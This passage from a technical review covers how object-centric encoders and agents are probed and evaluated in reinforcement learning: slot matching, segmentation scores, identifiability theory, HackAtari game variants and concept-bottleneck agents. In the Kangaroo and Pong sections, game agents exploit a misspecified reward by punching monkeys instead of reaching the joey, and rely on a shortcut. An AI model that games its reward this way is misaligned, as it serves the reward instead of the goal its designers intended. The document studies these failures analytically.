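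Wang and colleagues tested this by ranking random plans by distance in the encoding and by true distance in the simulator. The correlation between the rankings rose from 0.28 to about 0.41 with the extra training tasks. The higher correlation may explain part of the improvement, but it can't explain why DA-LeWM did so much better than the version that only learned to infer actions, because their correlations were nearly the same.

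The size of the difference is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues trained each version only once, for a single pass through the data. After ten passes, DA-LeWM succeeded in 98.7% of episodes, 2.7 points more than the published result for LeWM. Much of the original gap therefore reflects how quickly the models learned. On Reacher, a task of moving a jointed arm, the versions that hadn't collapsed all scored between 82% and 84% after one pass.

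A learned policy could adjust the weights itself, as a probe does, so the result may not apply to agents with learned policies. But a learned policy can also fail to use what an encoding contains. This happened in the benchmark by Yoon and colleagues when a simpler network replaced the transformer that processed SLATE's slots.

### Facts that a policy doesn't need

In theory, too, decoding accuracy and task success can differ, because an agent can act perfectly knowing only the facts that change which action is best. Suppose an agent stands in front of a toaster, next to a cup that may be dirty. It can put the bread in the toaster or turn the toaster on, and it earns a reward of 1 for turning it on with the bread inside. Any other attempt wastes a step, and the discount factor is 0.99.

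| Bread | Cup | Value of "put" | Value of "turn on" | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In hand | Clean | 0.99 | 0.98 | Put |
| In hand | Dirty | 0.99 | 0.98 | Put |
| In toaster | Clean | 0.99 | 1 | Turn on |
| In toaster | Dirty | 0.99 | 1 | Turn on |

The state of the cup doesn't matter for making toast, so an agent that encodes only where the bread is will do as well at that task as any oracle. The kitchen oracle of Carvalho and colleagues received "dirty" as one of its 14 features. A probe would not recover that feature from this agent's encoding, even though the agent makes toast perfectly.

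Bisimulation makes this idea precise. Two states $s$ and $s'$ are equivalent if every action $a$ earns the same expected reward in both and is equally likely to lead to each group $C$ of equivalent states:

$$R(s,a) = R(s',a), \qquad P(C \mid s,a) = P(C \mid s',a)$$

By this definition, the four states in the table reduce to two. Wang and colleagues trace similarity measures based on bisimulation to work by Ferns, Panangaden and Precup in 2004.

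Value equivalence, which they attribute to Grimm and colleagues (2020), applies a similar idea to world models. For a chosen set of policies $\pi$ and value functions $v$, it requires the model to give the same result as the real environment for

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\big]$$

where $s'$ is now the next state. If none of those policies and value functions depend on the cup, the model can leave it out of its predictions entirely.

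A policy can need even less information than bisimulation preserves. If the reward were 0.9 for toasting brown bread and 1 for toasting white bread, the two kinds would count as different states under bisimulation because their rewards differ. But the best actions would be the same for both, so the agent could ignore the colour of the bread.

What a failed probe shows depends on the task. If the agent later has to do the washing-up, it will need to know whether the cup is dirty, and the oracle already has that information. So a failed probe may help predict how well an agent would adapt to a new task, even when it is no guide to performance on the present one. To find out which facts the present task requires, researchers could retrain the oracle several times, removing a different fact each time. If the oracle does just as well without knowing whether the cup is dirty, there is little reason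 to expect a good pixel agent to encode that fact.

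## Checking slots and particles against the true objects

Slots have no fixed order, so researchers who want to read the toaster's state from a slot encoder first have to find the toaster's slot. Locatello and colleagues designed slots that don't specialise in one type of object, so no slot is reserved for toasters. Researchers therefore pair the slots with the objects in the simulator's records separately for each image.

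### Pairing slots with objects

The usual method gives each pair of slot and object a mismatch score, then chooses the overall pairing with the lowest total. Suppose a scene contains a toaster, a slice of bread and a cup, and an encoder has produced three slots. The scores in this table are invented, and a low score means a good match.

| | Toaster | Bread | Cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
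| Slot 2 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Slot 3 | 8 | 6 | 3 |

Slots 1 and 2 both match the toaster best. If slot 1 gets the toaster, the best total is 11, with slot 2 paired with the bread and slot 3 with the cup. If slot 1 gets the bread and slot 2 the toaster, the total is only 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, the lowest of the six possible pairings. Seven slots and seven objects have 5,040 pairings, but the standard Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

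In *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022) matched slots to objects in two ways. Mask matching compares the area each slot covers with the true outline of each object. Loss matching runs the probe on every slot and chooses the pairing of slots and objects with the lowest total probe error.

Loss matching needs no outlines, but it can hide mistakes. If the probe reads "bread" from the slot that covers the toaster and "toaster" from the slot that covers the bread, loss matching pairs each slot with the object the probe named, so neither mistake is counted. With mask matching, both answers would be counted as wrong.

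A probe that reads a single vector and describes all the objects at once can also score well under loss matching without using the image. If every scene contains one red and one blue object, the probe can always answer "red" and "blue", and matching will put them in the right order. Dittadi and colleagues therefore used the score that fixed answers could achieve as a baseline.

When there are more slots than objects, the spare slots stay unmatched and don't affect the probe's score, even if one of them contains part of an object.

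Particles also need to be paired with the true objects, but this is easier because each particle has a position field. Researchers can choose the pairing that minimizes the total distance between particles and objects in the image.

### Scoring the outlines

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how well the slots divide an image into objects. It is based on pairs of pixels, so it doesn't require matching slots to objects first. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of pixels that object $i$ shares with slot $j$, $a_i$ the number of pixels in object $i$, $b_j$ the number in slot $j$, and $n$ the total. Then

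$$S = \sum_{i,j}\binom{n_{ij}}{2}, \qquad T = \sum_i \binom{a_i}{2}, \qquad P = \sum_j \binom{b_j}{2}, \qquad E = \frac{TP}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(T+P) - E}$$

$S$ counts the pairs of pixels that belong to the same object and the same slot, and $E$ is the number of such pairs expected by chance. A perfect division scores 1, and a random one scores 0 on average. Researchers often exclude background pixels from the index.

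Suppose a toaster and a slice of bread cover four pixels each, and the encoder splits the toaster evenly between two slots and puts the bread in a third. Then $S = 1 + 1 + 6 = 8$, $T = 12$, $P = 8$ and $E = 96/28 \approx 3.4$, so the ARI is 0.70.

A common alternative, mean segmentation covering, takes the slot that best overlaps each object, divides the area they share by the area that either one covers, and averages the results. The table compares the two measures in this small example.

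| What the slots cover | Foreground ARI | Mean covering |
|---|---|---|
| Each object exactly | 1 | 1 |
| The toaster split in half between two slots | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| One bread pixel in the toaster's slot | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Both objects in one slot | 0 | 0.50 |
| Twelve pixels of wall in the toaster's slot | 1 | 0.63 |

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) falls more when one pixel is misplaced than when a toaster is split in half between two slots, although the split would be a bigger problem for someone looking for the slot that represents the toaster. The ARI doesn't change when that slot also covers part of the wall, because it counts only foreground pixels and the wall is background.

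The example shows that the ARI penalises splitting an object across slots, although the appendix to *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning* states that it does not. *Dual-State Slot Attention* (2026) describes a similar case, in which breaking the foreground into too many segments lowered the foreground ARI to 0.455. Two overlap-based measures fell further, to 0.381, and the paper gives them more weight than the ARI. Dittadi and colleagues prefer the ARI because it better predicts what a probe can read from the slots.

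### Segmentation and decoding in 250 models

Their study is the most systematic comparison of slots with true objects. They trained four object encoders on five sets of synthetic images, with two versions of a variational autoencoder as baselines. MONet and GENESIS pick out objects one after another, Slot Attention finds them all at once, and SPACE uses a grid of boxes. They used ten random seeds for each object encoder and five for each autoencoder on every image set, for a total of 250 models.

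The five image datasets are CLEVR (coloured 3D solids), Multi-dSprites (flat shapes on a grey background), Shapestacks (towers of blocks), Tetrominoes (Tetris pieces) and Objects Room (a room with up to three objects). Objects Room has outlines but no property labels, so the researchers used it only to test segmentation. For the other four, they froze each encoder, trained probes on 10,000 images and tested them on 2,000 new ones. One probe took all of an encoder's slots as input and predicted properties such as colour, shape and position.

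The probes usually predicted these properties accurately from the slots. They tended to be less accurate on the autoencoders' single vectors, though sometimes only slightly, and larger probes often didn't help.

The table shows the rank correlation between each of the two segmentation scores and the probes' success. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model with a better segmentation score was always easier to decode.

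| Images | Colour, ARI | Shape, ARI | Horizontal position, ARI | Colour, covering | Shape, covering | Horizontal position, covering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Multi-dSprites | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.72 | −0.31 | 0.02 | −0.36 |
| Shapestacks | 0.21 | 0.63 | no label | 0.31 | 0.46 | no label |
| Tetrominoes | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.54 | −0.01 | 0.05 | −0.45 |

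Dittadi and colleagues write that the ARI correlates strongly with decoding for all datasets and properties, but colour in Shapestacks is clearly an exception. Mean covering is a poor guide to decoding, perhaps because it penalises slots that spill into the background, even though such slots can still contain all the information about their objects.

The high correlations may also come partly from differences between methods. If they pool all four encoders, as the study's other correlations do, one method that is bad at both segmentation and decoding would raise them. The ARI might be much less useful for choosing between two runs of the same method. An agent with cleaner slots also won't necessarily perform better, since in the benchmark by Yoon and colleagues, cleaner separation was associated with lower task success.

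### Unfamiliar objects and scenes

Dittadi and colleagues then changed one object in each test image. They gave it a new colour, painted it in the style of Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*, or added a triangle to scenes for encoders trained without triangles. The encoders mostly still separated the objects, although the new texture sometimes lowered the ARI moderately. The probes did about as well as before on the unchanged objects but often much worse on the changed one.

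The researchers didn't ask the probes for the colour or material of objects with a new colour or texture, so the errors were in other properties, such as shape and position. Retraining the probes on the altered images hardly helped, so the encodings had evidently got worse and weren't just in a format unfamiliar to the probes.

Changes to the whole scene had less predictable effects. Covering part of the image with a grey square or adding more objects made little difference to segmentation, but cropping and enlarging the image often made it much worse. Decoding also got worse in many of these cases, and retraining the probes helped only a little.

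All of these images are synthetic, and the objects' properties are independent of one another. So the study doesn't show how encoders cope with regularities like those in a kitchen, where a slice of bread is more likely to be near a toaster than in the sink.

### Newer tests, including photographs

*Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning with Registers and Contrastive Alignment* (2026) still tests this way, using probes with mask matching on the MOVi datasets. The paper's encoder beat its competitors on category and position but not on the 3D box around each object, possibly because the image features it builds on lack fine geometric detail. Scores from different papers are hard to compare. *QASA* (2026) notes that the field has no unified protocol for predicting properties from slots, and that many papers skip the test or include only one baseline.

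There is also little evidence about how encoders handle new combinations of familiar properties, such as a blue cube when an encoder has seen only blue balls and red cubes. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) points out that most tests change only the number of objects. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) finds a consistent lack of evidence that object-centric methods learn from less data. That seems too pessimistic for agents, because Yoon and colleagues' slot agents learned the odd-one-out tasks in fewer steps than the other agents.

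In *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026) present the most direct challenge to using segmentation scores. They connected slot encoders to a language model, trained it to use the slots, and asked it questions about photographs. Across four encoders, the rank correlation between overlap with the true outlines and answer accuracy was −0.2. FT-DINOSAUR had the highest overlap (34.5%) but the lowest accuracy (61.0%), while DINOSAURv2, an older relative, had 27.3% overlap and 63.8% accuracy.

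The correlation is negative only because of FT-DINOSAUR, since the other three encoders rank in the same order on both measures. Unlike them, FT-DINOSAUR fine-tunes its underlying image network on a fairly small dataset, and Singh and colleagues suggest this may have made its slots less useful for answering questions.

In a second comparison, with eight encoders, they report correlations of 0.35 and 0.50 for two language models, but the scores they list give about −0.3 for both. The relationship is weak either way, which is consistent with Dittadi and colleagues' finding that overlap measures were unreliable. Singh and colleagues did not test whether the ARI predicts decoding on photographs.

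They also used gradients to find the slots that most affected each answer, and compared those slots with the objects the question was about. With the smaller language model, DINOSAURv2 answered 66.3% of these questions correctly. Its score was 11.9% when each correct answer was weighted by the overlap between the influential slots and the right objects. All eight encoders scored between 11% and 16% on this measure.

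So the information behind a correct answer often seems to come from slots that don't cover the object the question is about. Gradients measure influence imperfectly, and another attribution method gave even lower scores, from 7.6% to 9.5%. But someone who inspects only "the toaster's slot" could easily miss information about the toaster that the network uses.

### What theory guarantees

Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, worked out conditions under which an encoder must separate the true objects, even without labels. They assume that a function $f$ draws each image $x$ from a list of true slots:

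$$x = f(z_1, \dots, z_K)$$

Each $z_k$ contains the properties of one object, such as its position and colour.

The first assumption, compositionality, is that each pixel depends on at most one object. If $I_k(z)$ is the set of pixels that change when $z_k$ changes, then $I_k(z)$ and $I_j(z)$ never overlap for two different objects $k$ and $j$.

The second, irreducibility, is that the parts of an object share information. For any division of an object's pixels into two groups $S_1$ and $S_2$,

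$$\operatorname{rank} J_{S_1 \cup S_2} < \operatorname{rank} J_{S_1} + \operatorname{rank} J_{S_2}$$

$J_S$ is a table of how the pixels in $S$ respond to small changes in the object's properties, and its rank is the number of independent ways in which those pixels can vary. Suppose a toaster has a horizontal position, a vertical position and a brightness. If each half of the toaster reveals all three, the ranks of the halves add up to 6, but the whole toaster has a rank of 3 because the halves share information. Now suppose one slot describes two fixed lamps, each with its own brightness. Each lamp has a rank of 1 and together they have a rank of 2, so they share no information and count as two objects.

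The encoder has to meet conditions too. It must preserve all the information in the image, use exactly as many numbers as the true description, and have a decoder in which each pixel depends on only one slot. Brady and colleagues prove that every learned slot $\hat z_j$ then corresponds to exactly one true object:

$$\hat z_j = h_k(z_k)$$

where $h_k$ is some smooth, invertible function.

The proof relies on the limited space in the slots. Parts of two different objects take more numbers to describe than two parts of the same object, because they share no information. If one slot described parts of both the toaster and the bread, the encoding would run out of numbers unless it spread the description of some pixel over several slots, which the decoder doesn't allow. The proof doesn't require the objects to be independent, so it still holds if the bread is always next to the toaster.

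### Why a probe is still needed

The theorem says nothing about the order of the slots, so matching remains necessary. It also leaves $h_k$ unknown. Suppose an object has position $p = 2$ and colour $c = 5$. An encoder could store these as

$$u = p + c = 7, \qquad v = p - c = -3$$

The slot's two numbers, $u$ and $v$, together give the position, $p = (u+v)/2$, and the colour, $c = (u-v)/2$, though neither number is the position or the colour by itself. To find these formulas, a researcher needs to fit a probe to examples with known positions and colours.

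A linear probe may not be enough. Another encoder could store $u = p = 2$ and $v = c + p^3 = 13$. This encoding is also invertible, but recovering the colour means computing $v - u^3$, which a weighted sum of $u$ and $v$ can't do. The theorem allows both encoders, so a probe trained on one may fail completely on the other.

*Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (2025) notes that standard slot attention tends to entangle an object's identity with its position, size and rotation. Particles avoid part of this problem by storing position and size in their own fields, but a probe is still needed to read an object's colour from its appearance features.

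### How far real encoders meet the conditions

To test the theorem, Brady and colleagues scored how well slots separate objects. They matched slots to objects and used R² to measure how well each slot predicted its own object. They then subtracted the slot's highest R² for any other object, so a slot that describes both the toaster and the bread gets a lower score.

Among 180 small models trained on artificial data that met the theorem's assumptions, those that reconstructed the data well and kept different slots from affecting the same outputs scored high, as the theorem predicts. Models whose slots affected the same outputs scored lower.

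They then trained MONet, Slot Attention and a simpler autoencoder on images of two to four shapes. The scores again tended to rise as the models came closer to meeting the two conditions. But each slot had 16 numbers for an object with only five properties, and some of the extra room held information about other objects. The decoder apparently didn't use this information, so the reconstructed outlines could still look clean. But an agent's policy takes the slots as input, so it could learn to use this information. Deleting the bread's slot, for example, might not remove everything the agent has encoded about the bread.

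The assumptions also fail in ordinary scenes. A pixel showing a translucent cup depends on both the cup and whatever is behind it, and Brady and colleagues name reflections and the edges of overlapping objects as further exceptions. The theorem also doesn't cover SLATE, the most successful encoder in Yoon and colleagues' benchmark, because its transformer decoder can use every slot to draw any part of the image.

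Later work relaxes some of these limits. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) shows when slots are guaranteed to work for new combinations of objects as well. The decoder needs a suitable structure, and the encoder must be consistent with it, meaning that when the decoder draws a picture from a set of slots, the encoder recovers those slots from the picture.

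Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, allow objects to affect the same pixel, as long as the parts of one object interact in more complex ways than different objects do. They measure complexity with derivatives. If a pixel's brightness is $2a + 3b$, where $a$ belongs to the toaster and $b$ to the bread, both objects affect it, but neither changes the other's effect:

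$$\frac{\partial^2 x}{\partial a\,\partial b} = 0$$

If the brightness is $ab$, as when the toaster's lamp lights up the bread, this derivative is 1 and the interaction is more complex. The 2024 theorem covers both cases, and the 2023 theorem is the special case with no interaction. As before, slots are recovered only up to their order and an invertible re-encoding. The paper's experiments use synthetic images and a transformer whose training discourages slots from interacting.

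### A particle that changes before contact

Contact between objects makes it hard for any encoder to represent them separately, and it also makes many robot tasks difficult. DLPWM, a particle-based world model built by Ferraro and colleagues, is the clearest example. The table compares its reconstructions with DreamerV3's. SSIM measures structural similarity (1 is perfect), and LPIPS measures perceived difference (lower is better).

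| Scenes | SSIM, DreamerV3 | SSIM, DLPWM | LPIPS, DreamerV3 | LPIPS, DLPWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cube | 0.979 | 0.976 | 0.050 | 0.038 |
| Objects of several shapes and colours | 0.933 | 0.943 | 0.102 | 0.066 |
| New combinations of those shapes and colours | 0.936 | 0.943 | 0.096 | 0.064 |

DLPWM reconstructed the two shape–colour combinations missing from its training as accurately as the seven it had seen. Its predictions 15 steps ahead were about as good as DreamerV3's. Yet its policies struggled to grasp the cube, though they learned to reach it within about 100,000 steps. This happened with both of the networks Ferraro and colleagues used to combine the particles.

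To find out why, they looked at 39 moments in ten episodes when the arm touched the cube, and tracked the cube's particle before and after each one. The particle should change after contact, because the arm may move the cube. But its position, scale and appearance features began to change about ten frames before contact, when the arm was close. If the cube hasn't moved, a change in its encoded position is an error, and it occurs just when the policy needs to line up the gripper.

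However, some of the early change could be real. Each episode had about four contacts, so the frames before one contact may sometimes have come shortly after another, while the object was still moving. Comparing the particle's position with the object's true position in the simulator in each frame would show how large the error is.

Ferraro and colleagues call this shift "a key driver of unstable policy learning" in the abstract, but present it as a hypothesis in the body of the paper. They didn't correct the particles to see whether the policy would succeed. A direct test would give the policy the cube's true position during the approach and leave everything else unchanged. If the policy still couldn't grasp the cube, the cause would have to be something else. They also had only two training runs per condition, so it is uncertain how reliably the policies fail.

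Ferraro and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, giving the policy a running average of each object vector:

$$m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + (1-\beta) z_t$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, a 10-pixel error that lasts one frame would shift the average by only 1 pixel. A 10-pixel drift that lasts ten frames would shift it by about 6.5 pixels, so averaging may not help much with the problem they observed. The average also lags when the object really moves, which is why they would also give the policy the original vector.

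Despite these results, object vectors can still help with handling objects. *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?* (Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen, 2025) found that an object-centric encoder helped in complex simulated scenes where encoders of the whole image tended to fail. The policies learned by imitation, though, so they didn't have to learn to grasp from rewards.

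### Imperfect slots that still support a good policy

The robot-finger task in Yoon and colleagues' benchmark, set in the CausalWorld simulator, looks like the opposite case, because the agent with SLATE did at least as well as the oracle even though SLATE's slots were imperfect.

The agent had no joint readings, so it could get the finger's position only from the slots. They must have contained enough information about it, even though they didn't capture the finger accurately. The policy's transformer processes all the slots together, so it could combine information about a cube or the finger from several of them. The policy may also learn to compensate more easily for a split between slots that is much the same in every episode than for a particle that changes as the arm approaches.

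But the two results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks end at different points. In CausalWorld, episodes end as soon as the finger touches a cube, so SLATE's agent never had to grasp one. DLPWM's policies also learned to reach their target, and their trouble began with grasping. Training a SLATE agent to lift the cube and probing its slots for the cube's position as the finger approaches would show whether its encoding is more stable near contact or the task was just easier.

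## Using object encodings to inspect an agent

Ferraro and colleagues couldn't tell whether the shift in the cube's encoding caused their agent's trouble with grasping. To explain an agent's behaviour, we need to know which facts its encoding contains and how the agent uses them.

### Three causes of the same failure

Suppose an agent puts bread in a toaster and walks away without turning the toaster on. The agent's encoding may not contain the state of the switch. If it does, the policy may not use it, or may use it wrongly, for example by treating "off" as a sign that the toast is done. A better encoder would help only if the encoding lacks the switch's state.

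Earlier studies include examples of the first two causes. The detector that Yi and colleagues used in Crafter missed the player entirely. In the benchmark by Yoon and colleagues, SLATE's slots contained what the agent needed to find the odd object, but a simple policy network couldn't use it.

The Atari game Kangaroo is an example of the third. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that even agents given object positions from the game's memory stayed on the bottom floor and punched monkeys. When they added a reward for progress towards the joey, the agents completed the level. The agents already had the information they needed to reach the joey, but the original reward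 had taught them to use it to punch monkeys.

### Changing the game's memory

HackAtari, the collection of altered games that includes the Pong test described earlier, helps researchers find such problems. The source code of Atari games isn't public, so Delfosse and colleagues change a game's memory while it runs. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, one group of memory cells stores the cars' colours and another controls their movement. Setting all the colour cells to 0 turns every car black, and giving all the movement cells the same value makes the cars drive in line.

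Pong is harder to change because it stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two memory cells. If HackAtari overwrites cell 50, the game replaces the value at the next step, but overwriting cell 21 moves the paddle. HackAtari makes the opponent stand still while the ball is moving towards the agent by repeatedly resetting the paddle to its previous height.

Other variations change the layout of a level, remove enemies or alter the reward. The first release had 50 variations of 16 games, and by 2025 the collection had grown to more than 224 variations of 33 games.

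A lower score in a changed game could just mean the game is harder, so Delfosse and colleagues also tested people and trained new agents on the changed versions. These are some of the mean scores.

| Game and change | Agent, original game | Same agent, changed game | Agent trained on the change | People, original | People, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
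| Freeway, all cars black | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Boxing, player has one usable arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

The Pong and Freeway results are good evidence that the original agents relied on something they didn't need. People also found one-armed boxing harder. In Kangaroo, agents trained without monkeys also scored 0, probably because they never reached the joey by chance and so never received a reward. The original agent's fall to 0 therefore isn't evidence of a shortcut in how it perceives the game. The human scores are rough, since some games had only three players.

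### How researchers found the Pong shortcut

Delfosse and colleagues built a Pong agent that chooses its moves with a decision tree over named facts. When they followed the tree's choices, they saw that it compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This raised a suspicion that the HackAtari test later confirmed.

This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle up or down to follow the ball. The researchers let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames, and found a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers, which may make the paddle a more reliable guide.

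They then tested ordinary pixel agents with the opponent invisible but still playing, and the agents' scores fell to the level of random play. With the stationary opponent, the pixel agents did somewhat better than random play, which scores −20.1. The agents may have used the ball a little, or the stationary paddle may sometimes have been level with the ball by chance.

### Why decoding the ball wouldn't have revealed it

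The policy may not use a fact that a probe can decode from the encoding. In Pong, a probe for the ball's height might also succeed even if the encoding contained only the opponent's height.

When a linear probe predicts one quantity from another, its R² is the square of their correlation. With the correlation that Delfosse and colleagues measured,

$$R^2 = 0.996^2 \approx 0.99$$

A probe would therefore predict the ball's height almost perfectly from an encoding that contained the opponent's paddle but no ball. Its score would be higher than the 0.97 and 0.98 that Zhang's probes reached for the ball in Pong. A control task with random labels wouldn't expose the problem either, because the probe would be using a real relationship between the paddle and the ball.

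Testing the probe on frames in which the opponent's paddle stands still can show whether the probe depends on the ball or the paddle. If it depended on the paddle, its output would match the paddle's height instead of the ball's.

### A diagnostic procedure, applied to Pong

A person who suspects a shortcut can combine a changed environment, a probe and an intervention.

1. Change the environment so that the two facts no longer go together. Train a new agent there to check that the task is still possible.
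2. Train a probe for each fact on frames from the changed environment, and compare the scores with those for an untrained network.
3. Shift the agent's activations along each probe's direction and watch its actions. Use shifts that change the probe's reading by the same number of pixels, and compare them with random shifts of the same size.

Delfosse and colleagues completed the first step for Pong in HackAtari, and the newly trained agent's high score confirmed that the changed game is playable. They didn't report the other two steps for their pixel agents, but the table shows how to interpret the possible results.

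| Can a probe find the ball when the opponent stands still? | Does shifting the ball's encoded height move the agent's paddle? | Does shifting the opponent's encoded height move it? | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Can't test | Yes | The ball is missing from the encoding |
| Yes | No | Yes | The policy ignores the ball |
| Yes | Yes, but to the wrong height | Yes or no | The policy uses the ball wrongly |

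A "no" in the second column is weaker evidence than a "yes", because the encoding may hold another copy of the ball's height that the shift didn't change.

To repair the decision-tree agent, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from its list of objects and trained it again. The retrained agent could play against the invisible opponent. It also scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, about the same as the 17.2 it scored with the full list, which shows that it had never needed the opponent's position. ORBiT, which measures positions from the agent's own paddle, also kept its Pong score when researchers hid the opponent.

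### When games get easier

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same research group, examines how common such failures are. It compares agents with more than 120 people on 15 games, each with one change that should make the game easier or leave its difficulty much the same. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the changed version for 15.

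People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the change was a new maze. IMPALA, the most robust pixel agent, lost more than half its performance in 10 games.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between people and agents. The researchers chose variations on which most agents were already doing worse, so the results don't show how often a random change would cause a failure. People always played the changed version last, after the most practice. They were beginners with plenty of room to improve, whereas the agents had trained on 200 million frames. But none of this explains why the agents' scores fell so far in games that people found easier.

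A fall in score also doesn't identify its cause. In one version of Freeway the cars stand still, so an agent that has learned to wait for each car to pass could wait forever, even if it encodes every car's position correctly and uses all of them. Distinguishing this failure from a shortcut requires the probe and the intervention as well as the score.

Agents with object inputs did better overall. The decision-tree agents lost about 20% across the larger set of variations, the smallest loss of any type of agent. Changes of colour hardly affected them, which is unsurprising because they normally get their objects from the game's memory and don't receive colours. Most changes to the rules still caused large losses.

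### Agents that decide from named facts

The decision-tree agents are called SCoBots, short for successive concept bottleneck agents. A concept bottleneck is a stage at which a network has to express its input as named facts before it can go on. SCoBots have two such stages:

$$\text{frames} \rightarrow \text{objects} \rightarrow \text{relations} \rightarrow \text{action}$$

The first stage lists each object with its category, position and other properties. The second uses fixed formulas to calculate quantities from the list, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these numbers, and the researchers then train a decision tree to imitate the network. In Skiing, for example, a person can see that the agent steered right because the left flag was more than 15 pixels to its right.

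The table compares SCoBots with pixel agents after 20 million frames. "Guided" agents have a shorter list of facts, chosen by a person, and in some games they get an extra reward.

| Game | SCoBots | Guided SCoBots | Pixel agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 |

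On these figures, the bottleneck barely lowers scores, if at all. But the pixel agents could have done better. They scored 13,297 with somewhat different training settings in an older version of Kangaroo that doesn't randomly repeat actions.

Guidance made the Boxing agent worse. The person's list left out the boxers' previous positions, so the agent couldn't tell how fast they were moving, which may be why it lost 28 points. Shortening the list to make an agent easier to understand can easily remove information the agent needs.

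### Replacing the oracle with a learned detector

These SCoBots are oracle agents because they take their objects from the game's memory. To imitate a real detector, Delfosse and colleagues hid 5% of the objects at random and added position errors with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Agents that kept the neural network instead of the tree did about as well with this noise as without it in every game except Kangaroo. But random errors are fairly easy to cope with because they tend to cancel out over several frames, whereas a real detector may miss the same object every time.

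Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, used a real object detector, which learns from images and motion without labels. A clustering algorithm sorts the detected objects into categories, and a tracker follows them between frames. They extracted a set of if-then rules, rather than a decision tree, from the neural policy. They tried four configurations, and the table gives the best score for each type of agent.

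| Agent | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Neural policy, true objects | 19.0 | 97.0 |
| Neural policy, learned objects | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Rules, true objects | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Rules, learned objects | 14.4 | 51.8 |
| Pixel agent | 16.4 | 90.3 |

The neural policy's score dropped by about 2 points in Pong and 32 in Boxing when it used learned objects. Even the Pong result is fragile, because the rules scored below zero with learned objects in the other three configurations.

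Strangely, the detector was slightly more accurate in Boxing than in Pong, where it often missed the ball. Its score measured whether it found and classified the objects. A punch lands only from the right distance, so small errors in position may matter more in Boxing than missing the ball does in Pong.

The rules were also hard to read. Grandien and colleagues report that there were many rules with long conditions, and that several rules with conflicting actions could apply at once. An agent that uses only named facts can therefore still be too complicated for a person to follow.

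### Choosing which facts to check

A person can follow an agent more easily if it uses fewer facts. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to choose them. They start with a bank of yes-or-no facts and look for a small set that separates states in which actions have different values. For two states $s$ and $s'$, they measure

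$$D_{s,s'} = \max_a |Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)|$$

In the earlier toast example, the values are the same whether the cup is clean or dirty, so $D$ is 0 and the agent doesn't need to keep that fact. Turning on the toaster is worth 0.98 when the bread is in the agent's hand and 1 when the bread is in the toaster, so $D$ is 0.02 and the agent should keep the bread's location.

Raman and colleagues also guarantee that if the largest $D$ between any two states the agent can't tell apart is $\epsilon$, the agent loses at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. In the toast example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, this limit is 400, but the task is worth at most 1. The guarantee is therefore no practical help here, although the measure still ranks the facts sensibly.

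Even well-chosen facts have to be accurate. Raman and colleagues found that 95% accuracy per fact was enough for good results in MiniGrid, a simple game with a key and a door, but not in Pong. Their main Pong tests used 57 of the 228 facts in their bank. If each fact were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all 57 would be right in about 5% of frames. Real errors overlap because many of the facts are thresholds on the same position, but an agent that decides from dozens of facts will still often have at least one wrong.

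Named facts make such errors easier to trace. A person can correct a fact while the agent is running, and if the agent then chooses the right action, the error was in the encoding rather than the policy.

How often a concept appears is a poor guide to its importance. *Prism* (2026) describes a Go agent that assigns each position to one of a set of numbered concepts. The agent won every game against the program GnuGo. The researchers then replaced its moves with random ones whenever a particular concept was active. Its win rate fell by 9.4 percentage points when they did this for the most common concept, active in 33% of positions, and by 48.2 points for a concept active in 15.4% of positions. This shows where good moves matter most, but not whether the agent needs the concept to find them.

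### Changing a plan in Sokoban

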